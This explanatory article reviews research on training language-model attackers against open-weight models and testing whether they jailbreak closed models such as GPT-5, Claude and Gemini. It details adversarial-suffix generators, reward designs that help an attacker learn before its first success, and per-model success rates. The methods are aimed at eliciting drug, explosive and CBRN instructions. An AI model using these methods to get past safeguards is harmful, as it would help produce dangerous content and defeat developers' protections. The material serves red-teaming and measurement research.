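# Do jailbreak models trained on open-weight AI systems work against closed ones?

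## Trained attackers and what it means for one to transfer

A trained attacker is a language model whose weights researchers have adjusted so that it writes prompts that elicit a chosen behaviour from another language model, called the target. Usually the behaviour is one that the target's developer tried to prevent, such as helping with a crime. Some authors call the attacker an investigator or elicitor. Companies and academics build attackers for red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weak points before somebody else does. The easiest models to train an attacker against are those that anyone can download. Some attackers trained this way also succeed against commercial systems that were not used in training, while others fail almost completely.

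An open-weight model has parameters (the numbers that training sets) that anyone can download and run. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen appear most often in this research. A closed model, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, is available only through its developer's product or programming interface. The two groups differ less in ability than in who keeps control. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. The developer of a closed model can monitor traffic, add filters and shut accounts, but nobody can do that to a copy of an open-weight model on someone else's computer. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the 2026 edition of the same safety report, notes that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and to trace.

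A jailbreak is a prompt from the user that gets a model to give help its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides an instruction in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page, and the instruction diverts the agent from its user's task. Usage varies slightly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy written for the US standards institute NIST, covers both "direct" and "indirect" prompt injection, according to the OECD's summary, and the hidden instruction is the indirect kind. Researchers can train an attacker for either jailbreaks or prompt injections, and the main difference is what they check for in the target's answer.

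### Why practise on a model one can run

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) lists advantages that a developer's own testers have over outsiders. Two matter most for training an attacker. The testers can send as many queries as their computers can handle, and they can look inside the model. A downloaded model gives an outsider both. No company limits the queries or keeps a log of the failed attempts. The outsider can also read the exact probability that the model assigns to any given answer, which closed interfaces mostly hide. That probability is a very useful training signal because it can rise while the model is still refusing every time.

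Training an attacker on a practice model helps against closed models only if the attacks that work on the practice model also work on the closed ones. Perez and colleagues thought they often would, based on older work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err. That work showed that an input that fools one model often fools another, especially if the two make similar predictions. The researchers added that even attacks that fail on the second model can serve as training data for further attacks, which is still easier than starting from scratch.

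### The training loop

The attacker receives a goal, which describes the wanted behaviour, and writes a prompt. The target answers it. A judge, which may be another language model, a small classifier or a few lines of code, scores the answer. A learning algorithm then changes the attacker's weights so that prompts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The target's weights don't change, and the loop starts again with another goal.

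Perez and colleagues used this setup in a 2022 experiment. *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the first to automate red-teaming with reinforcement learning (learning from scores instead of from worked examples). The attacker was Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, the target was a chatbot built on the same model, and the judge was a classifier for offensive language. Before reinforcement learning, the attacker wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. After it, the strongest version of the attacker drew one more than 40% of the time. But 78% of that version's questions contained the same word, so it had mostly learned to exploit one weakness of this particular chatbot.

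That is a warning about transfer, and the mathematics shows where it comes from. Write $\theta$ for the attacker's weights, $D$ for the collection of goals and $r$ for the judge's score. Training against a target $T$ looks for the $\theta$ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

$$J_T(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim D,\; x \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid g),\; y \sim T(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(g, y) \,\big]$$

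For each sampled goal $g$, the attacker with weights $\theta$ writes a prompt $x$, and the training target $T$ produces an answer $y$. The average score over many such draws is $J_T(\theta)$, and training the attacker on $T$ produces the weights $\theta_T$. Zero-shot transfer is the same average measured on an unseen target $T'$, written $J_{T'}(\theta_T)$. Unseen means that $T'$ played no part in training and the attacker gets no further training on it.

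The first formula does not include $T'$. A trick that works on every chatbot earns the same reward as one that exploits a quirk of a single version of Llama, if both work equally well on that version. So when an attacker does transfer, the cause is something the two targets share or something the attacker had learned before this training began.

### What carries over

People use "transfer" to mean several different things. The oldest and simplest is replaying a fixed prompt on another model. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) define a transfer attack broadly, as one constructed using a different system from the one under test. *TAO-Attack* (2026), for example, uses the open-weight model Vicuna-7B to search for one string of characters to append to any request, then sends the same string to closed models. The attack worked 82% of the time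 on GPT-3.5 Turbo. It beat rival methods on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models, but its success rates on them were low. All four models are now old.

*SoK* (2026) also tested replay in the other direction. It built prompts on source models that included Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-v3, then replayed them on smaller open-weight models. Several methods did better on the new target than on the source model. The paper's explanation is that a prompt built against a well-guarded model may fail there but still work on a weaker one. That seems right, and it means that a high replay rate can reflect a poorly guarded target more than a good attack.

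In zero-shot transfer of the attacker itself, the attacker's weights are frozen and it writes new prompts for each goal, which it sends to a target it hasn't seen before. Blocking its earlier prompts is therefore not enough to block the attacker. But the attacker may have learned habits that work only on its training target. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), which trains an attacker to hold whole conversations, reports mixed results. Trained on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, the attacker averaged 80% on the targets the paper classes as in-distribution and 72% on those it classes as out-of-distribution. Among the out-of-distribution targets, it did well on a Qwen model and less well on a Llama model.

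An attacker trained on an open-weight model can also be trained further on the closed model's replies. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes this furthest by updating the attacker during the attack itself. The attacker tries a batch of prompts on the current target, a judge scores the replies, and the attacker's weights are updated before the next batch. Hu, Li and colleagues object to ordinary attackers because their weights are frozen once an attack begins. If an attacker succeeds after training on the closed model's replies, the success is no longer zero-shot. This training also gives up part of the advantage of practising on an open-weight model, because the attacker has to send the closed model many failed attempts, which its developer can see.

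### Counting successes

The usual measure of an attacker's performance is its attack success rate (ASR). ASR@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed, and ASR@k (pass@k in some papers) is the share of tasks on which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If every attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the same attacker on the same target has an ASR@1 of 10% and an ASR@10 of about 65%, because the probability that all ten attempts fail is $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$.

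Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a published comparison that gave one method 392 samples per request and its rival only one. With 392 samples, a request that has a 1% chance of success each time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The same calculation applies to the International AI Safety Report's finding that skilled attackers bypass safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, each needs only about a 7% chance of success to produce that result.

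But tasks are not equally hard. If an attack always succeeds on one task in ten and never on the other nine, ASR@1 and ASR@10 are both 10%. With an ASR@1 of 10%, ASR@10 can be anywhere from 10% to 65%, so converting one into the other requires the results for each task. When Chouldechova and colleagues varied the sampling settings of two Llama 2 models, the single-attempt rate mostly stayed near 20%, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as the output became more random. More requests had gone from almost no chance of success to a small one, which 49 attempts are enough to turn into a likely success.

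The judge adds errors of its own. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes, the expected result for single attempts is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Both error rates can change with the target, which is a problem for transfer studies because they change the target by design. In a worked example from the same paper, two systems each have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates average 60% and 46%. In a real case, judges often marked one harmless style of answer from Claude 2.1 as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Repeated attempts make the problem worse. A judge that wrongly counts 2% of failed attempts as successes, independently each time, would report an ASR@25 of about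 40% against a target that never complied.

### Why the baseline matters

An attacker's success rate on a new target has to be compared with an untrained baseline, which can be the success rate of plain requests or of the same attacker model before training, on the same target and with the same number of attempts. Suppose an attacker trained on Llama succeeds 60% of the time on a closed model. The training has achieved very little if plain requests already succeed 55% of the time, but a lot if they succeed 2% of the time. If $\theta_0$ is the attacker's weights before training, the gain from training is $J_{T'}(\theta_T) - J_{T'}(\theta_0)$.

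Mohammedalamen and colleagues added such a control because the earlier study they built on had none. Their attacker is a small program that learns which kind of edit another model should make to a prompt. It is not a trained attacker in the sense used above, but its gain over the control can be calculated the same way. Its best version reached 63% on Qwen3-4B and 59% on a model called Tiny-aya. Unmodified requests scored 16% on Qwen3-4B and 39% on Tiny-aya, so the gains were 47 and 20 percentage points.

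The baseline also has to get the same number of attempts as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B 160 plain requests, 50 times each and with the model's randomness turned up, and got at least one success on 83% of them. In an earlier study of the same model, also with about 50 attempts, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had a success rate of 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two studies did not use identical judges and many of the requests turned out to be fairly innocent. It still suggests that quite a few published attacks might do no better than repeating the plain request.

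### The investigator agents of 2025

*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues), first posted in February 2025, set the pattern for later transfer experiments. Several of the researchers worked at Transluce, the lab that tried an 8-billion-parameter attacker on GPT-5, Claude and Gemini that September. Earlier methods mostly ran a new search for every harmful request. Li and colleagues shifted that computation to training, in which one model, the investigator, learns to map any desired response to a prompt likely to produce it.

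Both the investigator and its training target were Llama-3.1 8B. Because it is easier to get a response from a prompt than to recover a prompt from a response, the researchers first collected ordinary prompts, recorded the target's responses, and trained the investigator to predict the prompt from the response. In the second stage, the investigator generated several prompts for each goal and was trained to favour those that made the desired response more probable. This tended to converge on a single strategy, often just asking the target to repeat something, so further rounds penalised prompts that earlier rounds had already found. The full objective has one term for success, one for variety and one for readable language. Everything ran on a single server with eight GPUs.

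The investigator succeeded against its training target on 42% of a 50-task test of harmful requests after the first stage and 98% after the second. The paper's headline figure is 100%. Separate investigators got the target to state common misconceptions in 85% of cases and to show signs of disordered behaviour taken from a psychiatric manual in 81%.

The researchers then tested the jailbreaking investigator on models it had not trained against. In the table, a "string" is an exact harmful sentence that the target must output, and a "behaviour" is a harmful request that it must comply with.

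| Target | Strings | Behaviours | Behaviours, synthetic first-stage data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B (training target) | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 75.8% | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, system message | 10.6% | 28% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, user message | 9.4% | 16% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.9% | 26% | 0% |

Transfer to a much larger Llama is close to complete. Transfer to the closed models is modest, and the counts are small (28% is 14 of 50 tasks). The figures are also for the best of 25 prompts per task, and the main text does not make clear how the best one was picked. The 28% is a much weaker result if all 25 prompts were tried on GPT-4o than if Llama's probabilities were used to pick one prompt per task to try on it. The authors also say that their judge lets some false positives through.

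In the main runs, the first stage of training used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Li and colleagues worried that it contained jailbreaks written by people, so they repeated the training with UltraChat, a synthetic collection. The last column shows the results. Attacks on the larger Llama still succeeded 88% of the time, but success on the closed models fell to nearly zero. Plausibly, the attacks that worked on GPT-4o and Claude relied largely on human techniques the investigator had learned from the chat logs, while what it learned from Llama's responses worked mostly on Llama models. The real conversations may also simply have taught it a more natural style. Testing the first-stage investigator on the closed models would help distinguish these explanations. The paper makes that comparison on Llama, where the success rate rose from 42% after the first stage to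 98%, but the transfer table doesn't include it for the closed models.

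## The first trained generators: models that write adversarial suffixes

The investigator that Li and colleagues trained in 2025 wrote readable prompts. A year earlier, several groups had trained models to write adversarial suffixes, which are strings an attacker adds to the end of a request so that the target answers instead of refusing. Most of these strings are gibberish made up of bits of words, code and punctuation.

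Before these generators existed, an attacker had to search for suffixes. The best-known search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), dates from 2023. It takes a stock opening with which a compliant answer might begin, then swaps pieces of the suffix to make that opening more likely. For a request $q$, a suffix $s$ and an opening made of the tokens (words or parts of words) $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the search tries to lower the loss

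$$L(s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(y_i \mid q, s, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Choosing good swaps requires access to the model's internals, so the search has to run on an open-weight model.

### AmpleGCG and the suffixes that the search discards

GCG returns the suffix with the lowest loss. *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) found that this is a poor way to choose. The loss adds up over every word of the opening the attacker wants, but a model that starts with a refusing word usually goes on to refuse. Suppose one suffix gives the first word of a ten-word opening a 20% chance and each later word 99%, so the whole opening has an 18% chance. Another suffix gives the first word 60% and each later word 85%, for a total of 14%. The first suffix has the lower loss, but a model that always picks the most likely next word will probably refuse after the first suffix and comply after the second.

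Liao and Sun therefore kept every candidate that the search had tried. Across 30 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, the share with at least one working suffix rose from 20% to 77%. Part of that rise comes from making more attempts. Still, the search had been discarding thousands of working suffixes per request, and these could serve as training data.

AmpleGCG is a Llama 2 model that Liao and Sun trained on pairs of requests and working suffixes. It took six minutes to write 200 suffixes for each of 100 new requests, while separate GCG searches for the same requests took 122 hours. To attack closed models, they trained a version on suffixes from four open-weight chatbots, two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco. With 200 attempts per request, this version succeeded on 92% of requests to the then-latest GPT-3.5 and 6% of requests to GPT-4. With 400 attempts, it succeeded on 98% and 12%. A single GCG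 suffix optimised on the same four chatbots worked on 12% of requests to GPT-3.5 and none to GPT-4. The test had only 50 requests, so AmpleGCG succeeded on just three GPT-4 requests with 200 attempts each and six with 400.

### Successors and newer targets

In *AmpleGCG-Plus*, Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) kept the same four chatbots but raised the number of training examples from about 23,000 to five million. They used a stricter judge to pick the examples and accepted only suffixes that worked on all four models. They compared the resulting generator with the original AmpleGCG and a rival called AdvPrompter, and offered it to researchers who state their affiliation and purpose.

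Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) designed *AdvPrompter* to write suffixes that people can read. The method alternates between finding suffixes that work on the target and training the generator on them. It doesn't need the target's gradients (the internal signals that guide GCG's swaps). Kumar and colleagues trained their own copy of AdvPrompter against Vicuna-13B. Each generator in the table had 200 attempts per request.

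| Generator | Open-weight models used | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmpleGCG | Vicuna, Guanaco | 93% | 6% | 20% | 16% |
| AmpleGCG-Plus | Vicuna, Guanaco | 96% | 12% | 24% | 18% |
| AdvPrompter | Vicuna-13B | not tested | not tested | 4% | 4% |

This test also used 50 requests, so AmpleGCG-Plus beat its predecessor on GPT-4o by one request. The 93% figure may be an average, since 93% is not a possible score on 50 requests. The gap between GPT-3.5 and the newer models is much larger than any gap between the two AmpleGCG models.

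Pretraining on ordinary language seems to help a generator write gibberish suffixes. Kumar and colleagues also compared two generators trained on the same examples, one starting from a pretrained Llama 2 and the other from random weights. Within 100 attempts, the pretrained generator succeeded on 96% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 74% for the other.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Self-Tuning LLMs for Enhanced Jailbreaking Capabilities*, trained a generator, ADV-LLM, without using GCG's suffixes. It starts from a human-written suffix, learns to extend it, and trains repeatedly on its own successes. A version trained only against Llama 3 reached success rates of 99% on GPT-3.5 and 49% on GPT-4 within 50 attempts. The human-written suffix made Llama 3 much more likely to comply even before any training, so human technique may account for part of the transfer, as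 it may with Li and colleagues' investigator.

Sun and colleagues measured success rates for AmpleGCG of only 22% on GPT-3.5 and 3% on GPT-4. The smaller number of attempts can't fully explain these low rates, because a generator that succeeds on 93% of requests within 200 attempts should succeed on at least 49% within 50, if attempts are independent. The two groups presumably used different requests, judges or versions of AmpleGCG. Success rates from different papers on suffix generators are not comparable.

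### Why many suffixes may transfer better than one

An attacker with only one optimised suffix has no alternative if it fails on the closed model. Past some point, further optimisation probably exploits quirks of the open-weight model that a closed model is unlikely to share. A suffix with a mediocre loss may depend less on those quirks.

A generator can also produce a hundred or more suffixes to try, which raises the chance that at least one works. The suffixes have to differ for this to help, since near-copies tend to fail together. AmpleGCG's suffixes were more than twice as far apart, by edit distance, as those from GCG's separate searches. Training only on suffixes that work on several models should also help, because it favours weaknesses those models share.

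Liao and Sun's results on GPT-3.5 fit this account. A single GCG suffix succeeded on 12% of requests. Using 140 suffixes from the same kind of search raised the rate to 56%, and using 200 from AmpleGCG, their trained generator, raised it to 92%. More than half of the improvement therefore required no trained generator.

### SALSA

Rajput and Subramanyam (2026), in *SALSA*, offer a mathematical argument for learning a distribution. Let $J(s)$ be the probability that suffix $s$ works on a randomly chosen request. If $p_A$ is the distribution of suffixes in the training collection and $p_\theta$ the generator's distribution, then

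$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_\theta}[J(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_A}[J(s)]\,\big| \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_s |p_\theta(s) - p_A(s)|$$

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no suffix in common. The inequality is true, but a generator that mostly writes new suffixes is at a distance close to 1 from any fixed list, and at that distance the inequality allows almost any result. So the case for SALSA rests on its experiments.

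SALSA is a small network trained on 1,686 GCG suffixes that an earlier project had found using Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. It is a borderline case of a trained attacker because it does not take the request as input, so it draws suffixes from the same distribution every time. With 100 attempts per request, it succeeded on 45% of 100 requests to GPT-4o. With the same number of attempts, AmpleGCG-Plus reached 22% when its training suffixes came partly from Vicuna and Guanaco, and 1% when they came only from Llama 2.

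As a control, Rajput and Subramanyam also drew 100 suffixes at random from SALSA's training collection for each request. These succeeded on 32 of 100 requests, compared with 45 for SALSA. So nearly half of SALSA's lead over the better AmpleGCG-Plus came from the collection, and the generator added the remaining 13 points. A standard two-proportion test of the 13-point difference gives a p-value of about 0.06, which suggests but does not establish that SALSA did more than memorise its examples.

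Its individual suffixes are weak. When Rajput and Subramanyam varied the number of attempts on the open-weight Llama-2-13b-chat, a single attempt succeeded 5% of the time. The last column shows the success rate expected if each attempt had an independent 5% chance.

| Attempts per request | Measured success | Expected from independent 5% attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% |
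| 25 | 73% | 72% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

The match is close enough to suggest that SALSA easily produces many suffixes that each have a small chance of working. By the same arithmetic, its 45% score on GPT-4o could reflect a success rate as low as 0.6% per attempt. Occasional judge errors probably don't explain that score, because they should also have raised the score of the Llama 2 version of AmpleGCG-Plus, which was 1%. The 1% result also suggests that asking GPT-4o the same thing 100 times with useless text attached rarely works.

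The version of GPT-4o that Kumar and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, though, and OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and GPT-5.6. SALSA succeeded on every request to three newer open-weight models, the largest of them Olmo-3.1-32B, but that is weak evidence that it would work against newer closed models, because their developers can add filters around them.

### Signs that transfer has weakened

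Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI companies' safeguards. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said he thinks gibberish suffixes still work, but that transfer from models whose internals the attacker can see works "a bit less well perhaps". He attributes this to the companies' training pipelines growing more different from one another, which makes it harder to find a good stand-in for a closed model. This is his impression, and he gave no figures.

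AmpleGCG-Plus learned from suffixes that worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and it succeeded against that model on 95% of 100 test requests within 200 attempts. Kumar and colleagues added circuit breakers to the model, a defence that trains it to disrupt its own internal processing when that processing turns harmful. AmpleGCG-Plus then succeeded on none of the 100 requests, and on only 10 of 520 in a larger set. Since a change in training can protect even the model the generator learned from, a closed model with quite different safety training could easily resist it too.

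*LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, May 2026) compared a range of attacks on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, including the paper's own methods, SRA and SRA+. Both search for short, readable additions to a request, and SRA+ uses an open-weight model such as Vicuna to guide the search.

| Attack | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 16% | 0% |
| GCG suffix from open-weight models | 31% | 0% |
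| PAIR (a language model revises the prompt) | 41% | 0% |
| TAP (a branching version of PAIR) | 43% | 0% |
| PAP (persuasive rewording) | 16% | 0% |
| SRA | 44% | 2% |
| SRA+ | 47% | 19% |

Every earlier attack's success rate fell to zero on GPT-5, but the comparison included neither the AmpleGCG models nor SALSA, so it doesn't directly measure the generators in this section. The GPT-3.5 results showed that a GCG suffix does much worse than a generator with 100 or 200 attempts.

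The zeros also reflect the combined effect of the models and a content filter, because Lian and colleagues reached the closed models through a Microsoft service that has its own filter. They report that GPT-5 often began a harmful answer to their prompts before the filter stopped it. A blocked answer is a failure for someone trying to misuse the product, but it might count as a success when testing whether GPT-5 shares weaknesses with open-weight models. The table doesn't show whether the model or the filter stopped each attack.

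### Would readable prompts do better?

There is a good argument that coherent prompts should transfer. A gibberish suffix depends on how a particular model processes odd strings, while any capable model can follow an argument or a role-play. Lian and colleagues make a version of this argument and claim to prove that coherent prompts transfer. Gleave says that many of the most effective techniques resemble social engineering. FAR.AI tried about 1,500 combinations of mostly public techniques on four closed models. It found hundreds that worked on most of the questions in at least one area of harm on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none that did so on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

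But readable prompts are also what developers see most often and train against. Liao and Sun chose gibberish partly because ordinary safety training rarely covers it. Readable suffixes also had no consistent advantage in the experiments. Of Kumar and colleagues' three generators, only AdvPrompter was designed for readability. It did worst, although it had learned from one chatbot instead of four. On GPT-4.1, PAIR and TAP beat the GCG suffix by 10 to 12 percentage points, while PAP did no better than a plain request. On GPT-5, all of them scored zero.

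SRA+ is the exception, but its 19% deserves some caution because Lian and colleagues tried four settings of their search on GPT-5 itself and reported the best. Three of the four gave between 16% and 19%, so picking the best does not explain the result. The fourth gave under 2%, so readability alone evidently isn't enough.

PAIR and TAP failed on GPT-5, but they use general-purpose language models that were not trained to attack. A trained attacker might do better, because it can learn which arguments work and adapt them to each goal.

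## An 8-billion-parameter attacker against GPT-5, Claude and Gemini

*Automatically Jailbreaking Frontier Language Models with Investigator Agents* (Chowdhury, Schwettmann and Steinhardt, September 2025) describes tests of trained attackers on GPT-5 and other closed models. Their lab, Transluce, is a nonprofit that builds tools for auditing AI systems. The attacker was Llama-3.1 8B, the same model Li and colleagues had used for their investigator.

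Transluce's headline figures, 78% on GPT-5-main and 92% on Claude Sonnet 4, were much higher than that investigator's results on closed models. But the headline figures came from an attacker that had trained on both models. Attackers that trained only on an open-weight model did very well on some closed models but almost never succeeded on GPT-5-main.

### The tasks and the two judges

Each of the 48 tasks is a request for detailed instructions involving illegal drugs, explosives, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Transluce trained each attacker on all the tasks together, so that what it learned on one could help with the others.

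One judge scored the target's answer and the other checked the attacker's prompt. The second judge is there to catch cheating. If only the answer counts, the easiest way to get a forbidden text out of a model is to put the text in the prompt and have the model repeat it. Li and colleagues' investigator often did something close to this. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reused Transluce's tasks and split the judging the same way. In that paper, a prompt that contains part of the answer or asks for fiction gets no credit, however the target responds.

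### A reward that rises before the first success

Transluce used two kinds of reward. The simpler one, the sampled reward, is the judge's score for the target's actual answer. It works on any model that answers questions, including closed ones.

Its weakness is that a well-trained target refuses nearly everything at first. The learning algorithm favours prompts that score better than others, so it can't improve the attacker when they all score zero. Burzyński and colleagues tested an attacker that was willing to write attack prompts but had no practice at it on Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B. On four of the tasks, it had no successes in about 5,100 prompts per task.

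The second reward, which Transluce calls the propensity bound (PRBO), avoids the problem by estimating how close the target is to giving a successful answer. The lab developed it earlier in 2025 to look for rare harmful behaviour in open-weight models. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, that work covered Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models and found cases where a model encouraged self-harm in response to an ordinary-seeming prompt.

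The idea is easiest to see if an answer either succeeds or fails. Let $A$ be the set of all successful answers to a request, and let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the target gives the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. The chance of success is the sum of $p(y \mid x)$ over every answer in $A$. Nobody can compute that sum, because there are far too many possible answers. But suppose there is a helper, $q$, that readily produces successful answers. Then

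$$\log P(A \mid x) = \log \sum_{y \in A} q(y)\,\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y)} \;\ge\; \sum_{y \in A} q(y)\,\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y)}$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. The right-hand side is an average over the helper's answers, so we can estimate it by sampling a few of them and looking up how likely the target was to write each one.

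Suppose there are only two successful answers, and the target gives them with probabilities of 0.03% and 0.01%, so the true chance of success is 0.04%. If the helper picks each answer half the time, the bound is about 0.035%. If it picks the first answer three times in four, matching the target's own proportions, the bound is exactly 0.04%. Someone who sent this prompt to the target 1,000 times would have only a one-in-three chance of seeing any success. A new prompt that doubled both probabilities would usually look no better from the samples, but the bound would double.

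Real answers are hundreds of words long, so the probability of any exact wording is tiny. Dividing by $q(y)$ corrects for this. If the prompt makes the target write much as the helper does, the ratio is close to one, however long the answer is.

Judges in practice give graded scores, so the reward has an extra term. Burzyński and colleagues write it as

$$R(x,y) = \lambda\, S(x,y) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x)$$

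where $y$ is an answer from the helper, $S$ is the judge's score, shifted so that a perfect answer gets 0 and anything worse is negative, and $\lambda$ sets how much a poor answer costs. On average, this is a lower bound on the logarithm of a softened success rate, in which a perfect answer counts as one success and a poor one as almost none. Any single sample can overshoot. Transluce's later version also takes an ordinary answer from the target and uses whichever of the two gives the higher reward, less a small correction. The helper's answers supply the signal early in training, and real successes can take over once there are some.

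This reward needs an open-weight model because it uses $\log p(y \mid x)$, the log-probability the target assigns to an answer it didn't write. Closed interfaces mostly don't provide that.

A denser reward does not always help much. Burzyński and colleagues trained attackers on eight of the tasks and tested them on 39 others, with three runs for each reward. On Gemma, attackers trained with the bound succeeded 60% of the time, against 7% for those trained with the sampled reward, and attackers from two of the three sampled-reward runs almost never succeeded. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 63% and 56%. That model often complied even with an attacker that had not been trained on the tasks, so attackers trained with the sampled reward had plenty of successes to learn from.

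The bound also failed badly when Burzyński and colleagues trained attackers on one hard task at a time. In 40 of 48 runs, the attacker itself was still refusing to write attack prompts at the end of training, and none of those 40 ever succeeded. Every run that used the bound on several tasks at once got past this refusal. Transluce had suggested that an attacker trained on a mixture of tasks learns skills from the easy ones that it needs for the hard ones. The sampled-reward runs on gpt-oss-120b fit that explanation, because they did well on the mixture and mostly failed on the hard tasks alone.

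### What the headline figures measure

Transluce's 78% is only for GPT-5-main, one of GPT-5's two main models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5-main was a fast model that answered most questions in ChatGPT, and a router sent harder ones to a slower reasoning model, GPT-5-thinking.

Both that figure and the 92% for Claude Sonnet 4 come from a run that used both models in its reward. This is the result that matters for the developers of these two models, because a small attacker with access to their replies could learn to defeat them. But the run is not evidence of zero-shot transfer, since neither model was an unseen target. The report's summary sentence obscures this by putting the two figures beside one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which comes from a different run trained only on an open-weight model, so a reader could easily conclude that one attacker achieved all three.

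The headline run helps interpret the transfer results, though, because it shows that an attacker the size of Llama-3.1 8B can write prompts that work on GPT-5-main. When an attacker of the same size is trained against other models and then fails on GPT-5-main, the failure is better explained by its not having learned which prompts work there than by a lack of ability.

### The runs trained only on gpt-oss-20b

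In the transfer runs, two attackers trained only against gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025. One trained with the propensity bound and the other with the sampled reward. Neither had trained against any of the seven models in the table.

| Unseen target | Trained with the bound | Trained with the sampled reward |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95% | 92% |
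| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18% | 26% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 6% | 5% |
| GPT-5-main | 2% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0% | 0% |

The first column averages 43%, which is far from the rate on any of the seven models. Transfer was nearly complete or nearly absent on every model except Sonnet 4, which fell in between. Sharing a developer with the training target made no consistent difference. OpenAI made gpt-oss-20b, GPT-4.1 and both GPT-5 models, and the attacks transferred to GPT-4.1 but hardly at all to the GPT-5 models.

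General ability doesn't explain the split either. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the most capable models of their time and the two easiest to attack. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks.

The table has no untrained baseline, but the gap between the two columns partly makes up for that. Both attackers started from the same Llama model, so an easy target would have been equally easy for both. Their rates on GPT-4.1 differ by 40 points, so the first attacker evidently learned something from gpt-oss-20b that works on GPT-4.1 and that the second attacker didn't learn. On Grok 4 the gap is only 3 points, and we can't tell from the rates alone whether the training was good or the target was permissive.

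The order reverses on Sonnet 4, where the attacker with the cruder reward did better by 8 points. This may be chance, because training runs of this kind vary a lot. On Gemma, for example, one sampled-reward run in Burzyński and colleagues' study did reasonably well while two identical runs failed.

Two of the low rates are hard to interpret because GPT-5-thinking and Claude Opus 4.1 had extra safeguards around the model. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5-thinking could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as if it could and turned on the corresponding protections. Such protections can make a large difference. Davies reports that testers needed about 5 hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful content. So the 6% and 0% may be due as much to the safeguards as to the models' own refusals.

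GPT-5-main was not in that category, but the attackers still succeeded on it only 1% or 2% of the time. OpenAI's own tests did not show it to be especially hard to jailbreak. When OpenAI combined known jailbreaks with requests about non-violent crime, GPT-5-main gave unsafe answers 6.6% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o, while GPT-5-thinking did so 0.5% of the time. Transluce's transferred attackers did slightly better on GPT-5-thinking than on GPT-5-main. The difference is only 4 points, but a model's record against known jailbreaks did not predict how it would rank here.

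### Transfer has a direction

Transluce also trained one attacker only on GPT-4.1 and another only on Claude Sonnet 4, and transfer between the two models was not symmetrical. It doesn't have to be mathematically, because the first attacker's success on Sonnet 4 and the second's success on GPT-4.1 are averages over different prompts sent to different models.

The rates in the table give a reason to expect attackers trained against Sonnet 4 to transfer better than those trained against GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 is the easier target, so an attacker can earn a high reward with many prompts that Sonnet 4 would refuse, and the reward does not push it toward stronger ones. Fewer prompts work on Sonnet 4, so an attacker that learns to find them will probably also succeed against more permissive models.

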